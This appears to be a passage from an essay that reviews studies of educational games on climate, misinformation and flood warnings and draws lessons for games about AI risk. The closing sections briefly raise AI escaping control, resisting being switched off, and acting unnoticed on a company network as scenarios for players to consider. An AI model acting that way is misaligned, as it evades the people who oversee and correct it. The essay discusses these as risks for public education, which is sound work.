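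Many players are surprised to see emissions fall on the screen while carbon dioxide in the air keeps rising. The facilitator explains this by comparing the atmosphere to a bathtub. If 10 litres a minute run in and 5 drain out, turning the tap down to 7 litres slows the rise but doesn't stop it. Humanity emits roughly twice as much carbon dioxide as land and oceans remove, so a small cut in emissions also only slows the rise. The delegations then negotiate again, and the session ends with a debrief.

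Rooney-Varga and colleagues surveyed players in eight countries before and after 39 sessions, each lasting 1.5 to 3 hours. The table converts the players' scores to a scale from 0 to 100 and gives each change in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Before | After | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing that people cause climate change | 74 | 85 | 0.27 |
| Knowing its effects | 89 | 92 | 0.35 |
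| Understanding how carbon dioxide accumulates | 33 | 50 | 0.35 |
| Sense of urgency | 74 | 79 | 0.38 |
| Hope | 61 | 65 | 0.20 |
| Intention to act | 81 | 85 | 0.28 |

These changes are small by the usual conventions. Players improved most on the bathtub question, yet half still got it wrong after an exercise that had shown them the answer. People can also overestimate a game's effect on themselves. In the survey afterwards, 81% said the game had increased their motivation to address climate change, but their average intention to act had risen by only four points.

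The study has an advantage over most surveys of this kind because 44% of its participants had to play as part of a course or programme that was not about climate change. They gained about as much as those who had chosen to play, so the results do not depend on self-selection. However, only 42% of the 2,042 participants provided a usable pair of surveys. Sessions with high and low response rates produced similar gains, which is reassuring, but the views of the missing players remain unknown.

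Americans who opposed government regulation of markets also felt more urgency, rising from 70 to 77, slightly above where supporters of regulation had started. This is encouraging for anyone making a game about a politically divisive subject, though the result comes from about 160 people.

The researchers also report much larger gains among people who started with low scores. The third of players who felt least urgency went from 59 to 69, while the third who felt most went from 88 to 87. Rooney-Varga and colleagues point out that people near the top of a scale have little room to rise. But extreme answers also tend to become milder when people are asked again, as in Orchinik and Rand's chatbot experiments. If this tendency moved both groups about 5.5 points towards the middle, the game itself would have added about 4.5 points to each, close to the average gain for all players. The game may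 therefore have affected the least concerned players no more than the others.

The study had no comparison group, which would have helped to answer this question. It also cannot show that the game worked better than a lecture, especially as the game includes one. Rooney-Varga and colleagues argue that earlier research found lectures and presentations to have little impact, but they left a direct comparison to future work. UMass Lowell's *How participatory simulation motivates climate action* summarises a later interview study in which players said they found World Climate more engaging than lectures. However, players could find the game more engaging without learning more from it.

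Players whose sense of urgency or hope grew also tended to become more willing to act. Once the researchers had accounted for players' feelings, those who learned more facts did not tend to become more willing. Rooney-Varga and colleagues see this as evidence against the idea that people fail to act because they lack information. But these are only correlations, and a player in a good mood after the game may give higher answers to several questions at once. Knowledge may also affect willingness to act indirectly, since players who learned more about the effects of climate change tended to feel more urgency.

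### The simulator on its own

A website can reach far more people than a three-hour negotiation, so it matters whether the simulator works without the role-play. One randomised experiment tested this with En-ROADS, a related simulator in which users adjust almost 30 settings, such as carbon prices and the energy efficiency of buildings, and see how the temperature changes.

The analysis covered answers from 249 students at the University of Hagen, a German distance-learning university. Three groups had eight minutes to find a combination of simulator settings that would limit warming to 1.5°C, with different amounts of guidance. A fourth group spent the same eight minutes studying screenshots of a combination that worked. Because all four groups saw the simulator's results but only three could change them, the experiment is a fairly direct test of interaction.

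Compared with people who saw screenshots, people who used the simulator thought subsidies for renewable energy and better energy efficiency would do less, and carbon pricing and new zero-carbon technology would do more. They had probably noticed how little the temperature changed when they adjusted one setting.

After eight minutes alone with a simulator, participants were no more worried about climate change, convinced that it was urgent or motivated to act, and they did not judge real political proposals differently. But the experiment could reliably detect only medium-sized effects, so it would probably have missed gains as small as those in World Climate. The session was also much shorter than an afternoon of negotiation, and participants had no one to negotiate with. The result doesn't prove that role-play is what changes people's attitudes, but it doesn't support the hope that a few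 minutes of moving sliders will change them.

The simulator also seems to have misled some people. Those who used it were more likely to choose carbon removal as the most influential measure, although current technology can remove only small amounts of carbon dioxide and needs a lot of energy to do so. People who had tried one setting after another with little success may have concluded that some other measure must work. A player who keeps losing an AI game could similarly come to trust, mistakenly, an option the game had not let them test.

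Evidence for longer-lasting effects comes from a study of En-ROADS combined with a role-play. *Interactive Role-Play with Climate Policy Simulation Can Motivate Evidence-Based Climate Action* (Rooney-Varga, Coleman and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 1,246 participants. Gains in knowledge and engagement persisted for six months, and some participants took action in the real world, whereas the earlier study measured only intentions.

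According to Climate Interactive's *New Study* (2025), many participants attributed their actions to the simulation. That is weaker evidence than finding that they acted more often than similar people who had not played. Someone who was already considering solar panels might buy them and credit the simulation. Climate Interactive also makes the simulator, and its executive director co-wrote the study, so a trial by outsiders would be especially valuable.

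### Better judgement or more suspicion

Researchers have run far more experiments on Bad News, a free browser game about misinformation that more than a million people have played. The player takes the role of a fake news producer, tries to win followers without losing credibility, and earns a badge for learning each of six techniques, such as impersonating someone or spreading a conspiracy theory. Its designers compare the game to a vaccine, in which a weak dose of manipulation prepares people to resist a stronger one.

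*Good News about Bad News* (Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2020), an early controlled experiment, compared the game Bad News with an unrelated game. The 196 participants judged 18 fake headlines before and after playing. Those who played Bad News became better than the comparison group at spotting misinformation techniques, and more confident in their judgements.

But someone who distrusts everything will also rate fake headlines low. Suppose Dana, the hypothetical nurse, reads ten true headlines and ten false ones, then plays a game.

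| | True headlines she believes | False headlines she believes |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 8 | 4 |
| After, if she has become more discerning | 8 | 2 |
| After, if she has only become more suspicious | 6 | 2 |

A researcher who looked only at the false headlines would report the same success in both cases. The difference would matter a great deal outside the experiment, because most people see far more true news than false. If 95 of every 100 headlines Dana saw were true, she would have judged 79 of the 100 correctly before the game. After the game, she would judge 80 correctly if she had become more discerning, but only 61 if she had become more suspicious.

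Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* by repeating the experiment with more true items. Four teams of psychology students each ran their own version. All four found that the game reduced belief in both false and true tweets, by the same or nearly the same amount.

Researchers can separate judgement from suspicion by calculating how often a person rates a true headline above a false one. Guessing gives a score of 0.5, and always telling them apart gives a score of 1. Trusting every headline less doesn't change the score if the person still ranks them in the same order. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed the available experiments on Bad News in this way. They found in all but two cases that players, including Basol and colleagues' players, had become more suspicious without getting better at telling true from false.

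One of the two exceptions was a study of 1,002 people in India, whose judgement improved noticeably. They saw one set of headlines before the game and a different set afterwards, so the second set might have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, gave the same headlines to 150 Indian participants but swapped the two sets for half of them. The average score was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after.

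This result counts against the earlier finding but does not explain it. The order of the headlines can't account for the whole difference between the two studies, because even participants who saw them in the original order failed to improve. Seabrooke and colleagues also acknowledge two weaknesses in their study. It had no comparison group, and each test used only two true headlines and six false ones, which gives just 12 pairs to compare.

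Researchers who support the game have conceded part of the criticism. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden, 2022) reports better judgement overall, but only among people who saw the headlines in one of two orders, and acknowledges that the choice of headlines may have skewed the result. In *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)* (Maertens, Götz and colleagues, 2024), a team that included the game's researchers predicted that players would become more discerning and less distrustful. Seabrooke and colleagues list the result among those where players became more suspicious but no more discerning. This is stronger evidence than another study by the game's critics would be, because the researchers had expected the opposite.

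A 2023 meta-analysis by Lu and colleagues, which pooled the results of many studies, appears to contradict this. It found that this kind of psychological inoculation improves people's judgement, but it included texts and other materials as well as games. In the studies that both analyses covered, Lu and colleagues too found that inoculation mostly lowered trust in real news. Some forms of inoculation may therefore work, but the case that Bad News improves judgement is weak.

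Adding exercises that tell players whether their answers are right seems to help. In one experiment that Seabrooke and colleagues review, with 2,558 participants, the judgement of players who also did these exercises barely improved (by 0.06 standard deviations), but their suspicion rose less than half as much as that of people who only played the game. Feedback on both true and false headlines presumably reminds players that believing too little is also a mistake.

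Even the fall in belief in fake headlines may not last. In longitudinal experiments that Maertens and colleagues published in 2021, the effect persisted for at least three months in people who took regular tests, but was no longer significant after two months in people who did not. The repeated tests apparently served as practice. The effects of other short interventions probably fade too. *Climate action literacy interventions increase commitments to more effective mitigation behaviors* notes that most studies in its field measure effects immediately, and that a growing number suggest these effects decay quickly.

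### Setting the flood alert

In VigiFlood, the player is an official who has to warn others about a danger. Its designer, Carole Adam, based it on floods that killed 15 people in the Aude region of France in October 2018. The authorities had issued an orange alert, the second-highest level, and many residents ignored it because they were used to orange alerts. By the time the authorities raised the alert to red, several towns were already under water.

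Each day the player sees an uncertain forecast and chooses one of four warning colours. The game's residents combine the warning with their own memories, giving it more weight the more they trust the authorities. Suppose a red alert means 200 millimetres of rain, but a resident who remembers false alarms would expect only 20 from memory alone. If her trust is 25%, she prepares for 65 millimetres, and if it is 75%, for 155. If she leaves home only when she expects more than 100, she leaves only at the higher level of trust. Trust rises slowly after an accurate warning, falls after a false alarm, and falls further after a flood without a warning.

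*VigiFlood* (Adam, 2020) is meant to make residents more forgiving when officials get the alert level wrong, by having them try to set it themselves. The software was unfinished, so Adam tested the idea with an online questionnaire that imitated the game. She received 80 answers, mostly through her own professional and family contacts, and had no comparison group.

The share of people who said they would stay vigilant after false alarms rose from 58.82% to 67.65%. These percentages, and the others Adam gives for this question, fit 34 or 68 answers but not 80, so the increase was three or six people. The share who would look for more information during an orange alert rose from 78% to 82%, while slightly fewer people intended to prepare their house or move their car. Adam acknowledges that participants may have given the answers they thought she wanted, and that they may not do what they intended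 under the stress of a real flood.

Her most useful finding is that people became more aware of how hard it is to set the right alert level, but no more aware of their own responsibility to protect themselves. Adam suggests that this was because the exercise concentrated on their assigned job of issuing alerts and did not show what residents do.

Games about AI laboratories may have the same effect. A player who has run an imaginary company learns how hard it is to slow down when a rival is close behind. That could make the player support rules that bind every company, or make them more forgiving of companies that cut corners. The player will not learn what a voter, an employee or a nurse could do about it unless the game includes such a role.

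### What carries over to AI

If a game about AI did as well as World Climate, it would raise players' worry by about 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations on the day they played. On a scale from 0 to 10 with a standard deviation of 2.5, that is half a point to one point. Dana's worry rose from 3 to 6, which is 1.2 standard deviations, about three times the average change in urgency among World Climate's players. Some individuals may react that strongly, but a developer should not expect a whole audience to. Even the lower figure may be optimistic for a browser game, because World Climate lasts for hours, has a trained or well-briefed facilitator, and was tested without a comparison group.

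The games differ most in how much evidence supports their rules. C-ROADS closely reproduces climate records going back to 1850 and matches the projections of larger models. Players who doubt it can change its assumptions, such as how strongly the temperature responds to carbon dioxide. Players whose pledges lead to 3.3°C of warming therefore learn something about the real atmosphere. In the Cambridge modification, every civilisation loses at 800 points because the designers picked that number, so the loss teaches players about the designers' choice rather than the real risk.

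The findings about knowledge therefore apply only to the parts of the AI argument that people can check, as they can with the bathtub. These include how exponential growth works, why two competing companies might both skip their safety tests, and how being switched off would affect a system's ability to finish a task. A designer could teach them as World Climate does, by letting players make a natural mistake and then explaining why it was wrong. But the climate studies don't suggest that a game could teach players the probability of an AI catastrophe, because no designer has a tested model that gives that probability.

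A designer without C-ROADS's data can still let players change the assumptions, as C-ROADS and *Map of AI Futures* both do. In an AI game, players could choose how likely training is to produce a system with dangerous goals, then see how much their best strategy depends on that choice.

The emotional effects of these games may carry over to games about AI more easily than the gains in knowledge. Rooney-Varga and colleagues speculate that players of World Climate become more fearful because they see the consequences of their own decisions, not because someone else frightens them. If so, the consequences don't have to be accurate to have this effect. A climate simulator with a serious error, or an AI game built on false premises, would probably alarm players just as much.

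The dispute over Bad News is also relevant to games about AI, which might help players recognise dangerous situations or might just make them suspicious of everything that involves AI. Researchers have no AI equivalent of a list of headlines known to be true or false, but they could describe several systems and ask players how much each could do without a person noticing. One might be a program that only recommends films, and another an agent that can write and run its own code on a company's network. A discerning player would become more worried about the agent but not the film recommender.

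Games about AI risk also differ greatly from games about other dangers in what players can do afterwards. Someone who has played a flood game can move their car to higher ground, and someone who has played Bad News can decide not to share a story, without anyone else's cooperation. Someone who has played a game about AI risk cannot align an AI system or make two companies slow down. They can support a law, talk to other people or join a group, but each of these matters only if many others do the same.

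Climate change requires both personal and collective action, but encouraging one may weaken commitment to the other. Stanford's *Why common climate messaging often backfires and how to fix it* (2025) reports on an experiment that taught people which personal choices do most to reduce emissions. Some participants learned actively and others passively. Both groups became more committed to changes such as eating meat with a lower carbon footprint, but less committed to collective action such as voting and demonstrating. An AI game that ended with tips on using chatbots carefully could also make players less committed to collective action.

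The World Climate study can't show whether games increase political action. Its score for intentions averages answers to four questions, about reducing one's own carbon footprint, talking to family and friends, talking to peers, and taking political action. That average could rise even if nobody became more willing to take political action. Anyone using the study to predict the effect of an AI game would need the answers about political action separately, since reducing one's carbon footprint has no close equivalent for AI.

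Nuclear war is more like AI in this respect, because ordinary people can do little to prevent it except through politics. NUKEMAP, a website by the historian Alex Wellerstein, lets visitors drop an imaginary bomb on a city and see the estimated damage and casualties on a map. The Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual-reality simulation by Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt, casts the user as a US president with only minutes to respond to a reported missile attack. Both make a remote danger concrete, but neither gives users a practical way to reduce it.

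NUKEMAP also estimates how much of a visitor's town a bomb would destroy, using measurements from real nuclear explosions, but it does not estimate how likely a war is. In most AI games, players learn at the same moment that AI can escape control and that it will do so at a certain point. A designer could separate these two ideas by telling players at the start that the game assumes an AI system has escaped, as RAND's exercises do, and asking only what they would do next.

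The climate research hints that hope may help move people from worry to political action. In World Climate, growing hope went together with a growing intention to act, even after the researchers controlled for urgency. They define hope partly as the belief that individual action can make a difference. An AI game that always ends in disaster might therefore frighten players without making them more likely to act, while one that is too easy to win might leave them thinking that someone else will handle the problem. A designer could test a middle course by ending the game with a real decision, such as whether to support a pending safety-testing bill. Researchers could then compare how many players and non-players had contacted their representative a month later, whether for or against the bill.
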